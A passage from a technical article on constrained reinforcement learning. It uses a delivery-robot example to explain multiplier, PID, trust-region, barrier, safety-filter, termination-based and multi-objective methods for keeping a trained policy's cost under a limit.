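The designer combines the requirements into a single reward by giving 1 point for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. The subtracted constants do not affect the agent's choices.

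| Weights | Best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R0 at every opportunity | Half the time in R0, too little left for R1 and R2 |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R1 | No time in R2 |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R2 | No time in R1 |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything | Every policy scores the same |

Setting both weights to 1 makes every policy optimal, including the coin-tossing policy and one that never leaves R1. No pair of weights teaches the agent the task.

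An agent that remembers where it has been can also spend a third of its time in each place without flipping a coin, by following the fixed cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2. An agent whose policy depends only on its current location cannot follow this cycle, because at R1 it cannot tell whether it has just arrived or has already stayed a step.

### Multipliers as part of the state

The remedy of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues gives the agent a memory of this kind. They make the multipliers part of the state, so the policy receives its location together with the current λ₁ and λ₂. During training, the agent practises with many different multipliers and learns the best behaviour for each. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the multipliers stay fixed while the agent learns what to do with them. They start to move once the trained policy is running:

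new λ₁ = max(0, λ₁ + η × (1/3 − share of recent steps spent in R1))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier reacts. In one simulation, the multipliers were updated every 10 steps with η = 0.5, so ten steps away from R1 raised λ₁ by about 0.17 and ten steps inside it lowered λ₁ by about 0.33. The multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on its time in R1. When it is high enough, the agent goes to R1 and stays until it has caught up. The simulated agent switched between always leaving R1 and always staying there. Either policy alone fails the task, but over the whole run the agent spent a third of its time in R1.

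The delivery robot can use the same method. Suppose λ starts at 0 and changes by 0.5 × (hazard cost − 1) after every trip. A short trip then raises λ by 1, and a long trip lowers it by 0.5. The robot takes the short route when λ is below 2 and the long route otherwise.

| Trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ before the trip | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
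| Route | short | short | long | short | long | long | short | long | long |

From the fourth trip on, the robot takes the short route exactly once in every three trips, without choosing at random. Its mean hazard cost exceeds the limit at first, at 1.5 over the first 10 trips and 1.05 over the first 100, and approaches 1 as the trips continue.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this behaviour. They assume that rewards are bounded, that some policy meets every requirement with a margin, and that measurements between updates are correct on average. If the agent always acts optimally for its current multipliers and the updates never stop, its long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. Its expected long-run reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where η is the step size and B is a bound on how far a single step can be from a requirement. In the monitoring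 problem, B is 2/3 and the optimum is 0.33, so the shortfall is at most about 0.11 with a step size of 0.5 and about 0.002 with a step size of 0.01. A smaller step size tightens this bound, but the agent then takes longer to correct an early excess.

This guarantee applies to an endless trajectory and sets no bound on the cost of the first 10 trips, or of any other finite stretch. It also doesn't provide a finished policy. If an engineer stops the updates and keeps the latest multipliers, the robot will always take the short route or always take the long one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress this point and extend it to methods that adjust the policy and the multipliers together during training. In their simulation of such a method, the policy kept switching between extremes. It took about 8,000 training runs to change after the multiplier had passed the threshold, because the agent had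 to relearn the other behaviour.

An engineer could also store every policy from the run and use each in proportion to how often it occurred. This is easy for two delivery routes but impractical for neural networks. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour, so the engineer would have to keep every network.

### Whether a single reward can express a limit

These examples bear on a long-running dispute over Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If so, constraints may be convenient but are never necessary. Szepesvári presents constrained problems as a direct challenge to a strong reading of the hypothesis.

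In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe a goal as a ranking of possible histories and gambles between them. They prove that a single reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four of the axioms are the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one time step to the next.

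Constrained objectives can break two of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, independence and continuity. Independence requires that if A is better than B, then A mixed with a third option C is better than B mixed with C in the same proportion. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B.

In the counterexample from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, an agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice. It must maximise the expected main reward while keeping the expected second reward at zero or above.

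| History | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let A be an even gamble between RL and RR, with expected rewards of 0.5 and 0, and let B be LL, with rewards of 1 and −1. A meets the requirement and B does not, so A is preferred. Mixing each half and half with RR gives expected rewards of 0.25 and 0.5 for A's mixture, and 0.5 and 0 for B's. Both mixtures meet the requirement, and B's has the higher main reward, so the preference reverses and independence fails.

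The delivery robot's preferences reverse in the same way. Under a limit of 1, "always short" is unacceptable and ranks below the one-in-three mixture. But if the robot follows each plan on only a third of its trips and takes the long route on the rest, "always short" ranks higher, with 8 points against about 6.7 for the mixture.

The counterexample to continuity keeps A as before, with B as an even gamble between LR and RR, and C as LL. B meets the requirement with a main reward of 0, so it ranks below A and above C. But a gamble between A and C breaks the requirement if it gives C any chance at all, so no gamble between them is exactly as good as B. The paper's own example uses RR as C and describes it as infeasible, which contradicts the paper's table, but the argument works with LL instead.

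Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, and prove that a single reward can express a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking follows some fixed weighted sum of those rewards. A single reward therefore cannot express the task of maximising one reward while meeting a threshold on another, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold or the two rewards rank all policies alike.

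In the delivery example with a limit of 1, raising the share of short trips improves the policy until the share reaches one-third. Any further increase exceeds the limit and makes the policy worse than every policy within it. A weighted score is linear in that share, so it cannot rise up to one-third and then drop, as this ranking requires.

Their definition of a task is strict, and a weaker one almost removes the problem. Skalse and Abate show that if a reward only has to make the desired policy optimal, one exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. A designer could, for instance, give a point for each action the policy would take, but would have to know the right policy before training. Skalse and Abate also argue that training on complex tasks rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly as well. This argument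 is strong in practice, since a reward that is right only at its maximum gives little guidance during training. Even the weaker definition does not help the delivery robot, because its best policy is randomised.

Vamplew and colleagues had already argued in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that important aspects of intelligence call for several rewards. Skalse and Abate say that case rests on qualitative arguments and biological evidence, whereas their own results are mathematical.

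One reply is that an objective that breaks the axioms may itself be flawed. Bowling and colleagues point out that constrained problems gain their extra expressiveness by giving up at least one axiom, though this does not refute them. The reply is somewhat persuasive for hazards, because a limit on expected hazard lets safe trips offset a dangerous one.

The reply is weaker for quantities that matter only in total, such as a company's monthly token bill. But the company can treat the whole month as one history and rank months by what they achieve and whether they end within budget. A single reward can express that ranking if the state includes the remaining budget.

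For some tasks that a single reward cannot express, adding information to the state solves the problem. Suppose an agent should take different actions in two places, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which place. A reward that depends only on the current place and action cannot express this, but a single reward can if the state also includes the agent's earlier choice. Bowling and colleagues trace such cases to a violation of their fifth axiom, which a richer state can fix.

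An expected-cost limit instead violates the independence and continuity axioms, and adding information to the state does not fix this. Sauté RL tracks the remaining budget and can use a single reward because it replaces the expected limit with one that applies to every episode. This is a different requirement, though a better one in many applications.

### When a large enough penalty is sufficient

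Penalties work best when the designer wants as little of the cost as possible. With a hazard limit of 0, any λ above 2 makes the delivery robot take the long route every time, and no tie arises. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight likewise keeps the cost to a minimum. Such a problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so the reward they can gain per unit of extra cost has a maximum. If the weight is above that maximum, the penalty for extra cost exceeds the reward gained.

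Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, turn this into a formula for tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible, whatever this does to the task reward. The reward for an unsafe ending then has to be below

(R_min − R_max) × D / C

and also below R_min. Here R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. C measures how much the agent's choices affect safety, as the smallest difference in the chance of a safe ending between two policies. (Equally safe policies have to be left out of this comparison, or C would be zero.)

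Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 0, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps on average. If the agent fully controls whether the ending is safe, C is 1 and the reward for an unsafe ending must be below −50. If the closest two policies differ by only 10 percentage points in their probability of an unsafe ending, C is 0.1 and that reward must be below −500. Longer tasks need larger penalties because a quick unsafe ending lets the agent avoid more of the negative step rewards.

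In a small example from the paper, the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. The agent loses 1 point per step, so it scores higher by ending the episode in the unsafe state unless doing so loses it more than 2 points.

Contrary to another part of the theorem, a weaker penalty does not always make the optimal policy unsafe. If one action leads straight to a goal worth 1 point and the other to an unsafe state worth −0.5, the agent chooses the goal, although the formula requires a reward below −1 for the unsafe state. The threshold is better understood as a safe choice for a designer who knows only the range of the rewards.

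The guarantee also requires that totals be undiscounted, since discounting can make a late penalty too small to deter the agent. The theorem further assumes that never finishing is infinitely bad. If the delivery robot could wait in the depot without penalty, a heavy penalty on accidents could make waiting its best policy. A safe policy in this sense will accept any delay for any reduction in risk, which few operators of delivery robots or cars would want.

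Finite penalties can also fail when the agent can adjust its exposure to a hazard continuously. Suppose the robot can cut across the edge of the hazard zone by any amount, and gains √c extra points by incurring a hazard cost of c. Under a penalty weight of λ, its best choice is c = 1/(4λ²). A weight of 5 leaves a cost of 0.01 and a weight of 50 leaves 0.0001, but no finite weight brings the cost to zero. The assumption of a strictly feasible policy fails here because the limit is zero and the cost can't be negative.

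Setting an enormous penalty to be safe can slow training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties lengthened training in a small grid world with lava. The right size is also hard to calculate, because C and D depend on every possible policy. Their practical algorithm therefore estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far. Where chance affects the outcome, the penalty keeps growing as the agent enters unsafe states, so it becomes large enough to prevent accidents only after some have happened.

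### What the theorems leave open

The zero-gap theorem applies to a search over all possible policies, but training searches only those that a particular neural network can represent. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap stays small if the network can closely approximate any policy. Their bound grows in proportion to ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest approximation error in any state and γ is the discount factor. For the same ε, this ratio is ten times as large at γ = 0.999 as at 0.99, so the guarantee is weaker for tasks with long horizons.

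They also concede that most networks in use do not meet this condition. A typical robot controller outputs the mean of a bell curve, sometimes with its variance, and draws the action from that curve. It cannot divide its choices between a sharp left and a sharp right without often choosing something in between, so the delivery robot could drive into whatever separates the two routes.

Training also finds only an approximate solution to each penalised problem. Paternain and colleagues tested the effect in a grid world with two bridges, the shorter of which was unsafe. The gap practically vanished when they solved every penalised problem with an exact shortest-path algorithm. It shrank more slowly when they took a single learning step on each problem instead. They then made the policy coarser, so that the agent had to act the same way in neighbouring squares. The gap grew, and the agent could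 not learn a successful policy with the coarsest version.

Small errors in estimated scores matter most when two options are nearly tied. At λ = 2, the delivery robot will take the short route on every trip if it overestimates that route's score by 0.1, and will never take it if it underestimates the score by 0.1.

Finite data adds noise of a similar size. Suppose the robot follows the correct one-in-three mixture and an engineer measures its mean hazard cost over 100 trips. The true mean is exactly 1, but the measured mean will fall between roughly 0.7 and 1.3 in about 95% of such batches. An update rule that reacts to this number will often raise or lower the multiplier when it should leave it unchanged. The theorem on trajectories allows for such errors because they average out over an infinite run, but actual training runs are finite.

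Finally, all of these results take the cost function as given. Suppose the robot's map shows only half of the hazard zone, so the short route has a recorded cost of 1.5 instead of its true cost of 3. With a limit of 1 on the average cost, the robot can then take the short route on two trips in three. The duality gap is still zero and the recorded average cost meets the limit, but the true average cost is 2.

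## Training algorithms that keep cost under a limit

The duality results guarantee that a suitable penalty weight exists, but an algorithm has to find it while training the policy, using only estimates of reward and cost from recent episodes. Most algorithms use the cost estimate to adjust a penalty. Others limit how far each update can move the policy, correct individual actions before the robot carries them out, or withhold reward after a violation.

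### Multiplier methods

PPO-Lagrangian is the usual starting point. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a standard training algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. The Lagrangian version adds a multiplier and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their cost.
2. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d)), where η is a step size.
3. Use PPO to improve the policy's score on reward − λ × cost.

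The penalty weight λ rises while cost is above the limit d and falls while it is below. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule from the upper bound g(λ) in the dual problem. The slope of g(λ) is d − cost, so λ must move against the slope to lower the bound. For the delivery robot with a limit of 1, the cost at λ = 1 is 3, so the slope is 1 − 3 = −2 and λ should rise.

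The method needs a cost measurement, a limit and a step size, but no model of the environment. It typically fails by oscillating. Suppose η = 0.5, λ starts at 0, and each round of training finds the best route for the current λ, choosing the short route if there is a tie.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
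| Route | short | short | short | long | long | short | long | long | short |
| Hazard cost | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

λ climbs to 3, falls back to 2 in two steps, and repeats this cycle for as long as training lasts. The average hazard cost over all rounds approaches the limit, from 1.67 after nine rounds to 1.2 after 30 and 1.02 after 300. But every single policy either exceeds the limit or is needlessly cautious, and the robot ends up with whichever one is current when the engineer stops training.

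The early excess follows from the rule. λ starts at zero and equals η times the total cost above the limit so far, so it can reach 3 only after the robot has built up 6 units of excess. With a larger η, λ reaches 3 after less excess but changes more at each update. Convergence proofs have usually required λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that many policies may then violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

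Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that most of these guarantees hold only for a mixture that picks at random among all the policies from training. The mixture requires storing every network, and any single pick can violate the limit badly. In practice, engineers deploy the final policy, which the guarantees do not cover.

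Averages can hide the swings from the engineer too. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated figure to walk while keeping its height below a cap. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but in a single run the figure alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, suggest a second cause besides the falling multiplier. An algorithm estimates future reward from the situations it has seen, and a policy that keeps leaving the safe region spends little time inside it. The algorithm's estimates of reward in that region may therefore be poor, which makes it harder to find a good policy that is also safe.

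### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier rule as a controller, like a car's cruise control. The ordinary rule is integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. λ rises as long as cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. Training then pushes cost far below the limit before λ comes down.

Their remedy adds two terms to make a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller:

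λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × rise)

The excess is cost − d. The accumulated excess is the running total of the excess, which cannot go below zero. The rise is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary rule.

Suppose the delivery robot learns gradually and can mix the two routes. Its mean hazard cost starts at 0 and changes by 0.4 × (2 − λ) each round, but is kept between 0 and 3. With only the integral term, at K_I = 0.5, the cost rises to 2.8, drops to 0, and then keeps oscillating between about 0 and 2. With K_P = 1 added, the cost peaks at 2.1, dips to 0.82, and stays within 0.06 of the limit from the fourteenth round on.

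With the proportional term alone and K_P = 1, λ could stay at 2 only if the cost stayed 2 above the limit, so the integral term has to supply the lasting part of the penalty. The derivative term responds to rising cost even when the cost is below the limit, which can prevent an overshoot. It ignores falling cost, so it doesn't slow improvements in safety.

PID control has more settings to tune, and the right values depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the right values of λ, K_P, K_I and K_D by 10. Stooke and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. (A gradient is the direction and rate at which changing the network's parameters changes the score.) They also divide the whole update by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier would otherwise cause a very large change to the policy.

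PID control cannot make a robot converge if it always switches to the best single route, because neither route has a cost of 1. PID control helps when the policy can represent the right mixture of routes and approach it gradually.

Moskovitz and colleagues use optimistic updates, which replace each gradient with twice the current one minus the previous one. This extrapolates the recent trend and moves the policy and multiplier toward the solution they would otherwise circle. Applied to the multiplier λ alone, it is a proportional–integral rule with equal weights on the proportional and integral terms. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the policy or only the multiplier optimistic is not always enough to stop the circling, so they change both.

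*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) compares an optimistic method with a regularised one, which adds terms that discourage extreme policies and multipliers. In a small experiment, both methods' final policies met the limit, while the ordinary method's violated it. Regularisation reduced reward a little because its extra terms shift the solution slightly.

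Lu and colleagues use an older technique, the augmented Lagrangian, which squares the violation. In terms of a cost limit, and leaving out a constant, the policy maximises

reward − (β/2) × max(0, cost − d + λ/β)²

where β sets the strength of the squared penalty. While the cost is above the limit, each round then raises λ by (β/2) × (cost − d). With β = 4 and λ = 0, the best delivery policy takes the short route on half its trips, at a mean hazard cost of 1.5. Over the next two rounds the cost falls to 1.25 and 1.125, and the excess keeps halving. Squaring makes the objective curve, so one particular mixture is best and the tie between the routes disappears.

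The guarantee covers the final policy, but in the settings that Lu and colleagues analyse, the number of gradient calculations grows as 1/ε⁶ for an error of ε. Halving the error can therefore take 64 times as many calculations. A very large β also makes each round's problem hard to solve numerically.

The SGPC method of Liu and colleagues uses a nearby safer action as a guide. When the estimated future cost of an action exceeds the limit, the algorithm tries small random changes to the action. It picks the candidate that best combines a small change with a low predicted excess over the limit, and training moves the policy toward it. The multiplier on this extra requirement stays in place after the policy becomes safe, so that it can correct the policy if it becomes unsafe again. The method depends on the cost estimate, which Liu and colleagues correct with a rough average offset.

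### Trust-region methods

Multiplier methods respond to costs that the policy has already incurred. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, predicts the cost of the next policy before adopting it. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, give its update as

maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to: current cost + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d, and KL(new policy, old policy) ≤ δ

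The advantage A is how much more future reward an action brings than the current policy's average choice in the same state. A_C is the equivalent for cost. KL divergence measures how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones, and δ sets the size of the trust region, where the predictions should be accurate.

A delivery robot that starts with the long route can take the short one slightly more often after each update. Once it takes the short route on one-third of trips, any further increase is predicted to push cost above the limit, so the updates stop increasing that share. No multiplier has to build up first, and the robot doesn't have to exceed the limit to find it.

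This works less well with a neural network. Zhang and colleagues list three sources of error in CPO. It samples a limited number of episodes, approximates curved functions with simpler ones, and only approximately solves a calculation involving a matrix with a row and a column for every network parameter. The new policy can therefore break the limit, and the recovery steps CPO then needs do not always work well.

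CPO does have a worst-case bound. An exact solution of its update problem, starting from a policy within the limit, has a cost of at most

d + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For long tasks this bound can be almost meaningless. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of about 140, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1.

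FOCOPS, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, avoids the large matrix. It first finds the best update without regard to what the network can represent:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp((A − λA_C)/temperature)

It then trains the network to match these probabilities as closely as possible. The temperature controls how sharply the policy changes. Suppose the delivery robot currently takes the short and long routes equally often. The short route has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 1.5, while the long route has a reward advantage of −3 and a cost advantage of −1.5. With λ = 3 and a temperature of 3, the share of short trips falls from 50% to 27%.

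FOCOPS still adjusts a multiplier, λ, with the same rule as PPO-Lagrangian, so some of the same lag can return. Its small policy steps limit how far the policy moves before λ responds. The temperature stays fixed at a value chosen by trying several.

When training starts with a policy whose cost is above the limit, the trust region may contain no policy that meets it. For example, if the robot starts by always taking the short route, no small change brings its cost from 3 down to 1, so the CPO problem has no solution. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces such cases to the initial policy and approximation errors. Its method combines the trust region with a penalty, so an update exists even when no nearby policy meets the limit.

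### Growing penalties and barriers

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) replaces the multiplier with a penalty on only the cost above the limit d, κ × max(0, cost − d), and increases κ during training. This removes the tie that occurs with an ordinary penalty. A barrier takes effect before the cost reaches the limit. The table shows the best policy for the delivery robot under each, with a limit of 1.

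| Penalty | Setting | Short trips | Mean hazard cost | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the excess only | κ = 1.5 | 100% | 3 | 12 |
| On the excess only | κ = 3 | 33% | 1 | 8 |
| Barrier | τ = 5 | 30% | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Barrier | τ = 10 | 32% | 0.95 | 7.9 |

Each extra unit of hazard exposure earns the robot 2 points. Exposure below the limit carries no penalty. Beyond the limit, any penalty weight κ above 2 outweighs the points gained, so the best policy sits exactly at the limit. The designer only needs a κ that is large enough, but until κ passes 2, the robot takes the short route every time. Near the limit, a small error in the measured cost also determines whether training applies the full penalty or none.

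The barrier rows follow the formula in Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*. While the cost is at least 1/τ² below the limit, the penalty is

−(1/τ) × log(d − cost)

which grows ever more steeply as the cost approaches the limit. Closer in, and beyond the limit, it continues as a straight line with slope τ. An ordinary logarithmic barrier becomes infinite at the limit and has no value beyond it, so it would fail as soon as one update overshot.

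Barriers leave part of the allowance unused. A larger τ leaves less of it unused, but makes the penalty change more abruptly near the limit. τ must also exceed the optimal multiplier, or the linear part of the penalty will be too weak to keep the robot under the limit. The optimal multiplier is 2 here, but it is usually unknown in advance.

Multiplier methods can keep a penalty in force while the policy is within the limit. In the nine-round example, λ was still 2.5 when the robot was taking the long route at no hazard cost. Yang and colleagues' objection that these methods impose no penalty until the policy has violated the limit is therefore only partly true. Their point about delay is stronger, because λ needs several rounds to reach the right level after the cost changes.

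They also state that their method's total violation over training is always lower than a multiplier method's, by an amount that grows without bound. This can't hold in every problem, because both totals are zero if the limit is so high that neither method ever exceeds it.

The algorithm also adds a bonus for exploring near the limit, in proportion to how strongly an action affects cost. The formula ignores whether the action raises or lowers cost, so both kinds of action can get the same bonus. For risky actions, the barrier therefore has to outweigh the bonus.

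### Alternating between reward and cost

Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO) chooses each update based on the measured cost, without using a penalty weight. If the cost is within the limit, usually with a small tolerance, the update increases reward. Otherwise, it reduces cost and ignores reward.

Suppose each update changes the delivery robot's share of short trips by 10 percentage points, and the tolerance is zero. If the robot starts with only the long route, the share rises to 40%, where the hazard cost is 1.2. It then alternates between 30%, where the cost is 0.9, and 40%. Smaller steps would keep the cost closer to the limit but take longer to get there.

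The method needs little tuning, but consecutive updates can undo each other, and noise in the cost measurement can trigger the wrong kind of step. With a limit of zero, a single recorded violation can devote an entire update to safety. In every update, *SB-TRPO* secures a fixed fraction of the cost reduction possible within the trust region, then uses the remaining room to increase reward.

*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) also improves safety step by step. It first solves a simplified problem whose solution is guaranteed to move closer to the set of policies that meet the limits, then trains the network to copy that solution. If each step halved the excess over the limit, a robot with a hazard cost of 3 and a limit of 1 would go to 2, 1.5 and then 1.25.

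By contrast, projection methods try to return the policy to the permitted set in one step. That requires a good estimate of where the limit lies, which isn't available early in training. The gradual approach can use a less accurate estimate, but the policy stays over the limit for longer, which is a serious drawback on a real machine.

### Filters that correct actions

All of these methods train one policy to handle both reward and cost, and the two can pull an update in opposite directions. A safety filter separates them. The task policy proposes an action, and the filter passes on the closest action that is safe:

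choose a to minimise ‖a − proposed action‖², subject to B(s, a) ≤ 0

The function B is at most zero for safe actions, meaning those after which the robot can still avoid harm. For example, a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v. At 2 metres from the wall, its highest safe speed is 2 metres per second. If the policy proposes 2.5, the filter reduces it to 2.

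Engineers can derive B from a model of the machine. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) estimates such a model from data. At each step, its filter searches for a backup trajectory from the next state to a known set of safe states. The filter can still allow a dangerous action if the model is poor or the engineers overlooked a hazard.

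*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) describes three weaknesses of ordinary filters. First, the smallest correction now may be a poor choice for the whole task. A delivery robot that has learned only the short route would drive up to the hazard zone and stop at its edge, safe but unable to deliver the parcel. Second, searching for the closest safe action takes too long on a machine with many joints. Third, sometimes no safe action exists, for example when a hard push sends a humanoid robot toward a person, so the filter has nothing to return.

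FAITH replaces the model with a learned estimate of harm. Let h(s) measure the harm in state s, with values above zero counting as unsafe. The estimate Q is the lowest peak harm that the robot can still achieve after taking an action:

Q(s, a) = max(h(s), lowest Q over all actions in the next state)

A second network replaces the search by learning to correct the task policy's actions in one pass. Its training loss is the squared size of the correction plus a heavily weighted penalty on any Q above the safe level. If every action is unsafe, this loss favours the least harmful one.

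The task policy then trains with the filter on and receives only task reward. Since the filter blocks the hazard zone, the delivery robot earns nothing by heading there and learns to take the long route. In theory, a perfect filter gives the best safe policy wherever safety is possible. Zhang and colleagues state that their learned filter is an approximation, so this result is not guaranteed to hold for a real robot.

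A learned filter can also become less reliable as the policy becomes safer, because a safer policy produces fewer examples of danger and therefore less evidence about where the danger begins. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, prove that the error bound on this kind of safety estimate grows as the share of violations in the data shrinks. FAITH reduces the problem by keeping unsafe examples from earlier in training.

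Filters work better for rules that must hold at every step than for limits on an average. A filter that let the delivery robot into the zone on one trip in three would need a record of past trips, similar to including the remaining budget in the state. The operator must also keep the filter running after training because the task policy may rely on it.

A complete backup policy can replace the filter. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on existing data. When the learner falls back on this policy, training treats the episode as ended, so the learner loses the reward it could have earned later. This encourages it to find safe behaviour that doesn't need the backup.

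### Ending reward after a violation

Early endings can also enforce limits without any backup policy. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, use this approach to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm under lunar gravity. Their algorithm, Constraints as Terminations, assigns each step a termination probability δ and multiplies the step's reward by the chance that the episode has survived so far:

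reward at step t × (1 − δ at step 0) × … × (1 − δ at step t)

The robot can continue moving in the simulator, but a violation reduces the value of the current reward and all later ones. For each limit, δ is

maximum probability × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

with the ratio capped at 1. If several limits are exceeded, the algorithm uses the largest δ. The lunar robot has soft limits on quantities such as joint torque, walking speed and foot slip, with a maximum probability of 25%. A violation half as large as the biggest recent one gives δ = 12.5%, and ten such steps in a row leave later rewards worth about 26% of their full value. Hard limits cover falls, strong foot impacts and contact by any part other than the feet. They have a maximum of 100%, so one violation removes all further reward.

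The method works with ordinary PPO, and adding a limit requires only a formula for measuring the violation. But soft limits do not guarantee compliance, and Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues expect the trained robot to keep violating them whenever the extra reward outweighs the expected loss. A second violation adds no further loss if it is no worse than the first, because only the largest δ counts. The team raises the maximum probability from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training, since strict limits at the start can leave the robot too cautious to learn its task.

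Under this scheme, ordinary penalties for motor effort can make breaking a limit raise the robot's score. Suppose a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 3 for power, a total of −2. If the robot pushes harder and breaks its torque limit, the power penalty rises to 3.2 and the total falls to −2.2. But with δ = 25%, the robot receives three-quarters of that total, or −1.65, which is better than the −2 it would have received for staying within the limit. Under a hard limit, it would receive 0, which is higher still.

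The multiplier 1 − δ shrinks penalties along with rewards. Motor power makes this worse because it rises with torque and joint speed, which the limits restrict, so the power penalty shrinks just when the robot is straining its motors. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that the penalty creates an incentive to violate the limit. The strength of that incentive depends on the rest of the reward. If the current and future rewards add up to a positive number, a violation still lowers the robot's return, though by less than the designer intended. If they add up to a negative number, as they easily can early in training, ending the episode raises the return.

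Their solution is to reward low effort instead of penalising high effort. The power term becomes

exp(−power/μ)

where μ is half the motors' normal peak power. The term is 1 when the motors do no mechanical work and about 0.37 when power equals μ, and it never falls below zero. With every reward term positive, a violation can only reduce the total.

With a positive power reward, a robot that stands still receives nearly the full amount, so the task reward has to make moving worthwhile. The reward curve also flattens at high power. Increasing power from four to five times μ lowers the reward only from 0.018 to 0.007, so an extremely wasteful policy gets little extra reward for using less power.

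### Training for many trade-offs

Every method described so far needs a limit, but for some costs a limit is hard to choose. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of motor effort. Before a robot has learned a task, it is hard to know how much effort the task requires. Designers can instead minimise effort while requiring a minimum task reward, but then they have to know what reward is achievable.

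Multi-objective training instead produces a range of policies for the operator to choose from. The useful ones form the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another. The simplest approach trains one policy for each of several penalty weights. These weights are again hard to choose because the quantities are in different units, and the approach can miss parts of the front, such as the delivery robot's mixtures of the two routes.

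Abdolmaleki and colleagues weigh the objectives by their influence on the policy instead of by their rewards. For each objective k, their algorithm estimates the future return Q_k of each action and calculates improved action probabilities:

improved probability ∝ old probability × exp(Q_k/η_k)

For each objective k, the designer sets a limit ε_k on how far the improved action probabilities may move from the current policy, and the algorithm finds the temperature η_k that matches this limit. The network then learns a compromise between the improved probabilities for all the objectives. Multiplying one objective's rewards by 1,000 changes its temperature but not its influence. Setting ε_k to zero removes objective k.

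If score and hazard cost had equal influence, the delivery robot would learn to use its two routes equally often, with a mean score of 9 and a mean hazard cost of 1.5. The operator can't predict these numbers from the settings, so they have to measure each finished policy. Repeating the training with other values of ε_k finds more of the front, but each policy requires a full training run.

For motor effort, this is a sensible way to decide, because the operator can see how much performance would be lost with each reduction in effort. It is riskier for hazards, because the operator would choose an acceptable level of danger after seeing how much extra reward it brings.

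## Experiments with simulated robots and games

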